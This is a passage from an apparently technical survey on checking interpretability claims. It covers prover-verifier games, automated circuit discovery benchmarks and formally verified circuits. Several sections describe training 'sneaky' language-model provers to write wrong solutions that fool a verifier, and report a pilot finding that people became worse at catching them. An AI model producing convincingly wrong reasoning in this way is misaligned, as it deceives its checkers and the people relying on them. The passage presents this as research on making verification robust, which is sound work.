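The improvement in completeness is large. High soundness means little on its own, since the pixel version's soundness was above 96% even though its classifier usually could not identify the right class. Turan and colleagues also concede that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They use the bound to motivate their method and do not measure it in their experiments.

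Another experiment used training images with a misleading cue, such as grey cubes that appear mainly in one class. On the three-class version, with no clean training images, the concept game scored 94.2% on clean test images, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary nonlinear classifier that used the same concepts. Morgana can't expose a cue that predicts the label throughout the training data, just as no test can tell which bit a network reads if the bits are always equal. When 1% of the training images were clean, the game scored 97.1% and the classifier 94.8%, so the game seems to make better use of a few exceptions.

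### The order of play

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single prover that always argues for "yes". Training rewards the prover when the verifier agrees, and rewards the verifier for the correct answer. The same prover is therefore helpful when the correct answer is yes and hostile when it is no. Anil and colleagues asked which equilibria of this game, meaning pairs of strategies that neither player has reason to change, give a complete and sound way of checking.

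The answer depends on who commits to a strategy first, and on when the players see the problem:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy | It can adopt the strategy "always give this answer", which involves no checking |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier | The prover sends messages that reveal nothing |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Good checking is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover |
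| Verifier commits first, then sees the problem | A strategy pair is an equilibrium exactly when the checking is complete and sound |

The second row follows from the prover's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half of the answers are yes. If the messages are useless, the verifier gives 50% every time, for a loss of 0.69. If they are informative, it might give 99% to true claims and 1% to false ones, for an average loss of 2.3. A prover that commits first therefore does better by sending useless messages, even though they persuade nobody. When the verifier commits first, it has to choose a rule that works even against the prover's best response, as soundness requires.

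This is a good reason to fix a checker before an adversarial search begins. Anil and colleagues, however, updated the two networks in turn, because computing a true verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and optimising the messages directly. The results of these attacks are better evidence than accuracy during training, because a verifier can score well in training by recognising some quirk of its usual prover's false messages.

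In one of their two tasks, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a plus sign. The verifier had to determine the plus sign's colour but could see only part of the grid, so the prover sent it coordinates. Under both attacks, at least 99% of the frozen verifier's "yes" answers were correct, compared with 0% for a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover. Both verifiers recognised all the true cases, so only the attacks revealed the difference between them.

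### Helpful and sneaky language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems with known answers. To show why the game might be useful, they first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

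In each round of the game, the researchers first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mix of solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained one large model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next round restarted both models from their original weights, so only the verifier's training examples carried over.

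Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. Later verifiers generally took more training steps to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. When given equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover, verifiers from later rounds also ranked a correct one highest more often.

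Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The researchers couldn't rule out poor training settings in either case. Still, a stronger checker apparently isn't always better if the search has access to a similar model.

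Over the rounds of training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. This is the most encouraging result, because the training used no human judgements. Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed. If it holds, the training that makes the helpful prover's solutions clearer also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

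*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

### Later games

Kim and Lee removed most of this loss of accuracy, using a suggestion from the 2024 paper. They first train a solver for accuracy and then freeze it. A separate translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and is penalised for changing the final answer, while a sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. On a test set of 1,024 maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained with the older method scored 22.3%. These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee note that their version of the older game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. They didn't test the translations on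 people.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the 2021 result about verifier-first equilibria depends on restrictions on the players' strategies, such as requiring that the prover never randomise. Without these restrictions, neither equilibrium nor soundness guarantees the other. Their game lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds, as in the interactive proofs of complexity theory, and scores both players on the worst input instead of the average. With these changes, approximate verifier-first equilibria again match valid proof systems.

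Letting the verifier ask questions helped when the task suited it. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs had the same structure. It could pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while the single-message game brought no improvement.

The second experiment was more realistic. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier, which had to detect subtle bugs in Python programs. The two best games, both with several rounds, improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. They also reduced the number of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. But when the researchers changed the training method to stop verifiers from rejecting nearly everything, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose a lot while the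 games' changed little, so a good part of the original advantage probably came from a badly trained baseline. The improvement on these worst cases is more interesting, although the experiments trained for average performance rather than the worst-case performance the theorem requires.

### From answers to internals

None of these games checks a claim about how an existing network works. Kirchner and colleagues state that a legible solution lets someone verify the answer while ignoring how the prover reached it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, and their translations were faithful 99.8% of the time. Faithfulness means something much stronger in interpretability, since a translator could get a perfect score on their measure with derivations that the solver never used.

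Merlin–Arthur classifiers come closer, because Arthur receives only the selected features. But they replace the original network instead of explaining it. Merlin receives the whole input, and how it selects features remains unexplained. The concept version adds another unexplained network, which decides what concepts are in the image.

A version for circuits might have a helpful prover propose true explanations of a network and a sneaky prover propose false ones that the verifier accepts. The verifiers above learned from maths problems with known answers, images with known labels and programs with test cases, but for most claims about a network's internals, nobody knows the right answer. Researchers could use a faithfulness score to label the examples, but the verifier would then learn to accept the same false explanations as the score. Networks with a known algorithm built into them would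 provide reliable labels, but the verifier might not generalise to networks trained normally.

Soundness would also be weaker than in complexity theory, because these experiments measure it only against the few provers that training produced. Wäldchen and colleagues propose that an auditor could test a company's hiring system with the auditor's own Morgana. They add that this requires the auditor's Morgana to be as powerful as the company's Merlin, but a company might have much more computing power than its auditor. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover of the same type, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

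A learned checker that must be sound, meaning that it never accepts bad reasoning, may reject much good reasoning while it learns. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a checker that learns which reasoning to accept from a stream of examples, starting with a finite list of candidate rules. If the checker may make both kinds of error, it can follow the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each error then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so with 1,024 rules it makes at most about ten errors. If it must never accept bad reasoning, it has to reject whenever any remaining rule would reject, and each false rejection may eliminate only one rule. In the worst case, it rejects good reasoning 1,023 times before it learns the right rule.

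## Tests of automated circuit discovery on real and planted circuits

Automated circuit searches check circuits with a fixed formula instead of a trained network. The formula measures how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full network's, and the search often optimises the same formula or a very similar one. Because the formula takes little compute, researchers can easily rerun a search on new data, score its output in another way, or try it on a network whose circuit they already know.

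### Three search algorithms

The algorithms below treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections between them. They delete an edge by replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. One of their tasks is "greater-than", in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The corrupted prompt uses a year ending in 01, which rules out almost no two-digit numbers.

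ACDC compares outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. If the network gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the circuit gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. ACDC works backwards from the output, testing each edge with all the earlier deletions still in place. If giving the edge the corrupted signal raises the circuit's average divergence from the full network by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays deleted. Otherwise ACDC restores it.

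The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence but not the total increase, so a thousand deletions at τ = 0.01 could add almost 10. The order of the tests can also affect the result, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. Each edge gets the score

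|(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e|

where e is the signal along the edge and L measures performance on the task, for example how strongly the network prefers the right name to the wrong one. The algorithm averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. L can't be the KL divergence from the intact network, because that divergence is at its minimum before any edge changes, so all its derivatives are zero.

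EAP assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Suppose L falls by 1 for each unit of change in the signal but stops falling after 2 units. If the corrupted signal is 4 units away, EAP estimates an effect of 4 when the true effect is 2. Such errors are common. On a task about documenting Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects.

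Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, and carries the mixture

z · (clean signal) + (1 − z) · (corrupted signal)

Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes the circuit towards a chosen size. The algorithm then rounds each number to 0 or 1. Unlike EAP, which scores edges separately, edge pruning can account for how edges interact. On a varied version of the name-completion task, it matched the next-best method's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. In Code Llama-13B, which is about 100 times as large as GPT-2 small, it found circuits that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges. Such a circuit still has about 1,500 edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues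 could interpret only parts of it.

| Method | Score that drives the search | Main scores reported |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | rise in KL divergence after each deletion | agreement with circuits found by hand; KL divergence on held-out prompts |
| EAP | estimated change in task performance | agreement with circuits found by hand |
| Edge pruning | KL divergence, with a target size | KL divergence and task performance; agreement with compiled circuits |

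A wrong circuit can do well on these scores for several reasons. The score may be too weak to detect a real difference between the circuit and the network, and a stricter score helps with this. The search may have exploited quirks of the score or the prompts that it optimised, and a check that the search never optimised helps here. Or several circuits may fit equally well, and the search returns only one of them. In that case, neither remedy helps unless it happens to separate those circuits.

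### How much the score depends on the ablation

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is the most studied circuit in any language model. "Interpretability in the Wild", the paper that introduced it, reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the network's preference for the right name when the heads outside it are set to their mean outputs, with a separate mean for each position in the sentence.

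Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied how its faithfulness was measured. Scores were generally lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when components were ablated at every position rather than only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of edges at particular positions, and the test closest to this description gave a median well above 100%, which means the circuit typically gives the right name a larger advantage than the full network does.

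The score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the network's preference for the right name is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.3. Averaging the preferences first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 300%)/2, or 188%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit, where a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

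These choices are not always errors. Mean ablation preserves whatever is the same in all the prompts, including the information that the next word should be a name, while zero ablation destroys that information. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that behavior as given. They worry that researchers seldom state which question they are asking. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

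### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether six published circuits behave as an ideal circuit should. Two came from networks with a program compiled into their weights. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained transformers, for name completion, greater-than comparison, Python documentation and induction. None of the tests reused the score used to find the circuits.

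- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, either the circuit or the network does better at the task. Each should win about half the time, and the circuit fails if the data show that the split is more lopsided than 60 to 40.
- **Independence.** After ablating the circuit, the researchers check whether the remaining network's performance still varies with the full network's from prompt to prompt. If it does, the circuit has left out something relevant.
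- **Minimality.** The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much it matters when they delete a random added edge. The circuit fails if deleting one of its own edges matters no more than that.

The compiled circuits behaved as expected. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test. The circuits for name completion and greater-than failed all three tests.

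Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't prove a failure, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often these tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test ignores the size of the errors. A circuit that does far better than the network on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass, much as the false XOR hypothesis passed causal scrubbing. Still, all four circuits from trained networks failed the equivalence test.

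The discovered circuits still did much better than chance. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of it. The discovered circuits were imprecise, though. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

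The evaluations of ACDC and EAP used circuits found by hand as the right answers, so they penalize a search for correctly leaving out a useless edge that those circuits include. Conmy and colleagues had warned that the hand-found circuits probably included superfluous edges and missed important ones.

Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating random parts of the network. On the name-completion and greater-than tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole network when they substituted activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they set activations to zero. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

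### Worst cases

An average can hide inputs on which the circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such inputs for three of these circuits. For each task, it combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the network's and the circuit's outputs on all one million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
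|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Name completion | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The name-completion circuit failed most severely on ordinary sentences in which someone gives a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the documentation circuit's ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't appear in the real prompt. In the greater-than circuit's worst cases, the real prompt had a year like 1694, which allows few completions, while the corrupted prompt had 1601, which allows nearly all of them, so any leak from the corrupted prompt had a large effect. The circuit's top answer still matched the network's in all ten of these cases.

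This is a harsher test than the circuits were designed for. In the original name-completion data, the two prompts in a pair differed only in the names, whereas here the objects and places could differ too. The KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit can score poorly while still preferring the right name. These differences may explain why even the averages are so high, but not why the scores are worse for kisses and necklaces than for other objects.

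About 1,050 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, but a limit that holds for every input requires formal verification.

### Checks that the search didn't optimise

Conmy and colleagues reported the KL divergence of ACDC's induction circuits on held-out prompts. Using held-out prompts guards against overfitting, but not against a flaw in KL divergence as a score.

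Conmy and colleagues also checked whether the searches were too powerful by running ACDC and two rival methods on reset networks, which no longer have the trained network's ability to do induction. As expected, all three methods got much closer to the original output when they searched the trained network. But the two rivals could also improve their scores on reset networks, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. One of the rivals, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Edge pruning does the same for edges, so the same worry applies to it. Bhaskar and colleagues used up to 100,000 examples for edge pruning, which should limit overfitting but is far below the 2.1 million samples that the union bound requires for 30,000 edges.

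The choice of evaluation can reverse the ranking of two search methods. Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP beats ACDC because its circuits agreed better overall with those found by hand. This surprised them, since EAP only approximates the measurements that ACDC makes. Makou and colleagues compared how much of the network's accuracy the circuits retained. They used EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP that averages the derivative over several points between the corrupted and clean signals. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2–15% of the accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. A method that ranks edges separately can include an edge without the others it needs to form a path.

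The check used by Makou and colleagues is close to what ACDC optimises, so it favours ACDC. Agreement with circuits found by hand is a measure less tied to either search, but those circuits contain many useless edges. A fairer comparison requires a network whose circuit is known.

### Planted circuits

Tracr compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the network works. *Tracr* (2023) says that anyone is unlikely to ever compile a full language model this way, but compiled networks are still useful for testing interpretability tools.

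Even in compiled networks, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. One such network computes the fraction of characters so far in a string that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Resampling replaces this signal with an identical one, so the edge looks useless, whereas zero ablation removes the signal and makes the edge look essential. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the circuit but searched with resampling, and ACDC did poorly. When Miller and colleagues instead counted only the edges that matter under resampling, ACDC and both rival methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Edge pruning also recovered the circuits of two compiled networks perfectly. These networks are useful for finding mistakes in a test, but they are too easy to distinguish good search methods from mediocre ones.

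*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 networks that are more natural, each trained to contain a known circuit. Of these circuits, 85 come from compiled programs and one is a simplified version of the name-completion circuit. Training continued until each network passed two tests on all the validation data. Changing a component inside the planted circuit had to change the output exactly as the program predicts, and changing a component outside it had to leave the output the same. For numerical outputs, a change of less than 0.05 counted as no change. Without the second test, a network could learn another mechanism alongside the planted one.

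### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines one planted circuit with tests on ordinary language models. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Entrants search for circuits using public data, and the organisers score the results on a private test set. For name completion, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

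The benchmark measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards, and plots it as a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. A CMD of 0 is best, and it increases when a circuit does either better or worse than the network. For the planted circuit, the benchmark reports the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, which is about 0.5 for guessing.

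Arad, Belinkov and colleagues published the standings in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* in November 2025. The table shows CMD except in the column for the planted circuit. "Llama" is Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
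| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Stable edges (Nikankin and colleagues) | – | 0.02 | 0.45 | – |
| Combined methods (Mondorf and colleagues) | – | 0.03 | – | – |

Arad and colleagues single out the stable-edges method for its CMD scores and the combination of four searches for its CPR scores. The leading methods were almost tied on name completion. Plain EAP with resampling beat both versions of EAP-IG on the hard ARC questions.

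EAP with resampling did far better than EAP with mean ablation on name completion in GPT-2, but slightly worse at finding the planted circuit. The rankings probably differ because the benchmark computes CMD with resampling, which gives an advantage to searches that also use resampling, whether or not they identify the mechanism better. One planted circuit in one small network is weak evidence, but such a gap would be expected if the searches were partly fitting the score.

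CMD is also barely affected by how well small circuits perform, because circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only about 1% of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits did nothing up to 0.5% of the edges and matched the network perfectly from 1% upwards, its CMD would still be about 0.01. ACDC's greater-than circuit had 0.2% of the edges. CMD's insensitivity to small circuits may be why EAP-IG does well on the benchmark but so badly in Makou and colleagues' comparison.

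High CPR scores also need careful interpretation. The combined method scored 2.43 on name completion in GPT-2, so its circuits' average preference for the right name was more than twice the full network's. Such circuits can be useful for finding the components that help with a task, but they don't describe what the network does. They can't be the circuits that gave the method a CMD of 0.03, because an average of 2.43 would make CMD at least 1.43.

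A second track tests alignment maps. Mueller and colleagues found that maps trained with knowledge of the variable worked best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are often used to split activations into interpretable parts, did no better than the network's own neurons. Later entries reported by Arad and colleagues improved on these results with nonlinear maps. A more flexible map can fit the score in more ways, so it needs stronger controls.

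### Several circuits that all pass

Méloux and colleagues avoided search error by enumerating circuits. They found 85 perfect circuits in a single XOR network, then trained many networks of different sizes on simple logic tasks and counted the explanations that passed in each.

The number of passing explanations rose quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations increased from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignment maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

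The totals overstate the problem because the definition counts two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and many circuits may differ only by a redundant component. Still, the XOR network had perfect maps for two different algorithms, so double counting doesn't explain the whole problem.

Enumerating every circuit in a large network is impossible, so Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and enumerated the circuits in only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 that worked. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that redundancy can occur in a larger network, but not that the 3,209 circuits work in interestingly different ways.

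Redundancy means that a search may return a different circuit each time. Arad and colleagues report that an edge's EAP-IG score can change sign between samples of prompts from the same task. The stable-edges method recomputes the scores on many resamples of the data and drops edges whose scores keep changing sign. Méloux also worked on a 2025 variance analysis of circuit discovery, which Sheng and Fu (2026) cite in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* as evidence that circuits are sensitive to methodological choices. Sheng and Fu use similar statistics in their own study.

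Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple Lean proofs and asked whether two of them used the same circuit. Training had forced 75% of the weights in one of the two to zero. They took the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two lists. This gave a high overlap of 0.67, mostly because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program took whichever came first in its list, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When the researchers broke ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.03.

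When the extraction was repeated on one network, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78–0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75–0.77 for random selections of the same size. Between the two networks, the overlap was 0.16, the same as the random baseline.

Some of Sheng and Fu's claims held up much better. When they compared networks with different training histories, the circuits ranked in the same order by size under different extraction choices. They also identified components that belonged to the circuit for a two-rule proof but not to the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse network, ablating these components cut accuracy on two-rule proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or more. That result supports a claim about what the components do, even if another extraction would have produced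 a different circuit. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, threshold, tie-breaking rule and random baseline along with any claim about circuits.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid picking one explanation by asking only whether two networks work the same way. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that supposedly don't matter, then checks whether the two sets of variants have similar activations. They calibrated it on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, with 100 networks for each. Networks running the same algorithm were highly similar. Average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting-based algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

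On name completion, the method separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models, which agrees with earlier research. But it had to rely on published circuits to decide which components didn't matter. If one of those circuits is wrong, the variants may no longer work the same way as the original, so errors in the earlier search can affect the method's results.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. They point to a dispute over alignment maps, in which critics had shown that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, so a map can pass the intervention test while misdescribing the mechanism. Defenders answered, among other things, that the map still predicts the effects of interventions and lets people steer the output. Similarly, in physics, the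 Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

The reply is convincing for tested predictions. All 85 XOR circuits give the right output on every input, so any of them works for someone who wants only the output. The reply is less convincing for control, because someone who disables one circuit to remove a behaviour may find that another circuit still produces it. The reply also doesn't justify a weak score, because a circuit that goes wrong on sentences about kisses and necklaces fails at prediction too.

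## Circuits checked by formal verification

A benchmark score covers only the tested inputs. A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photo by at most a small amount per pixel. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier as the checker in a circuit search. The search may delete a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit still agrees with the model throughout the region.

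### What the verifier proves

The user gives the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unsafe output. The verifier looks for an input in the region that produces an unsafe output, or proves that there isn't one.

A verifier can't try infinitely many inputs, so it calculates bounds on the output. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is always 0. But if x lies between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds the terms separately can show only that the output is between −1 and 1. It can tighten this bound by splitting the region at x = 0. For negative x both terms are 0, and for positive x the output is x − x, so the bound in each half is exactly 0.

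The number of splits can double with every neuron, and verification is NP-hard in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues limited α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to 45 seconds for most queries. A query that times out returns "unknown", which isn't enough to justify a deletion, so a timeout can cause a false rejection but not a false acceptance.

A verifier normally examines one network. To compare two, Hadad and colleagues stack the circuit beside the full model, feed both the same input, and set the components outside the circuit to zero. An output counts as unsafe if the two scores for the correct class differ by more than a tolerance δ. The certificate therefore states that

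|model(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of the original image

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

### The same search with two checkers

Like ACDC, the search is greedy and works backwards from the last layer, deleting each component if the circuit still passes the check without it. Hadad and colleagues ran this search with an ordinary checker, which compared the circuit with the model on a batch of three images, and a certified checker, which covered the whole region around each image. The search, tolerance and zero ablation stayed the same, so any difference in the circuits is due to the checker.

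The researchers then used the verifier to test whether each finished circuit was robust, meaning it stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The datasets contain small photos (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for steering an aircraft (TaxiNet).

| Dataset | Components in network | Ordinary: size | Ordinary: robust | Ordinary: time | Certified: size | Certified: robust | Certified: time |
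|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The 100% was guaranteed in advance, because the final test checks the same property that every deletion had to preserve. A perfect score on the measure a search optimised is usually weak evidence. Here it is strong evidence, since a proof leaves the search no flaw to exploit unless the verifier itself has a bug. (That is possible, as α,β-CROWN is a large program and not a small kernel like Lean's.)

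The ordinary circuits matched the model on three images, but most of them failed to match it on images that look almost identical. The certified circuits avoided these failures with only one to three more components on average.

However, the gap may overstate the value of proof. The ordinary checker tested only unchanged images, so it could drop components that matter only for changed ones. A checker that searched the region for bad inputs, without proving anything, might catch many of these failures in much less time. Hadad and colleagues compared only the ordinary checker and formal verification.

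The gap also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. In another MNIST experiment, the circuit only had to keep at least half of the top class's lead over the runner-up. The ordinary checker's circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and 73% were robust, while the certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

The regions were tiny, with ε between 0.001 and 0.015. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. A larger region makes the certificate stronger, but the circuit includes nearly the whole network and so explains very little. Each certificate also covers only three images and doesn't extend to other images of the same class.

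### Certifying the patched values

Hadad and colleagues also used the verifier to test circuits under a range of ablations. The circuit runs on a fixed image x, while the components outside it take the activations that the full model produces on another image z. The verifier checks the circuit for every z in a region around x. This tests the circuit against an infinite set of ablation values that the network can produce, instead of a single choice such as zero or the mean.

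| Dataset | Zero ablation: size | Robust | Mean ablation: size | Robust | Certified: size | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 100% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 100% | 176 s |

These percentages leave out cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which amounted to 31% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on MNIST.

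On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller than the others even though the test is stricter, probably because it is lenient in another way. If z is almost the same image as x, the components outside the circuit keep nearly their normal activations and still carry most of the information. If the region shrank to x alone, a circuit with no components would pass. Consistent with this explanation, the average MNIST circuit shrank from 23.2 neurons at ε = 0.05 to 11.3 at ε = 0.005. In a later experiment that required both kinds of robustness, one run returned an empty circuit.

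Causal scrubbing takes its replacements from quite different inputs, so it removes much more information than the certified patching test does. The certified patching test shows which components the model needs to keep its output steady under small changes. This is a narrower claim than saying that those components recognise the digit.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A certificate of agreement doesn't show that every component in the circuit is useful. The full network agrees with itself, after all. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes. It takes two bits, x1 and x2, and its output is the XOR of all the nodes:

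- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The equal pairs cancel, so the output is x2. A deleted node contributes 0, and a circuit works if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs.

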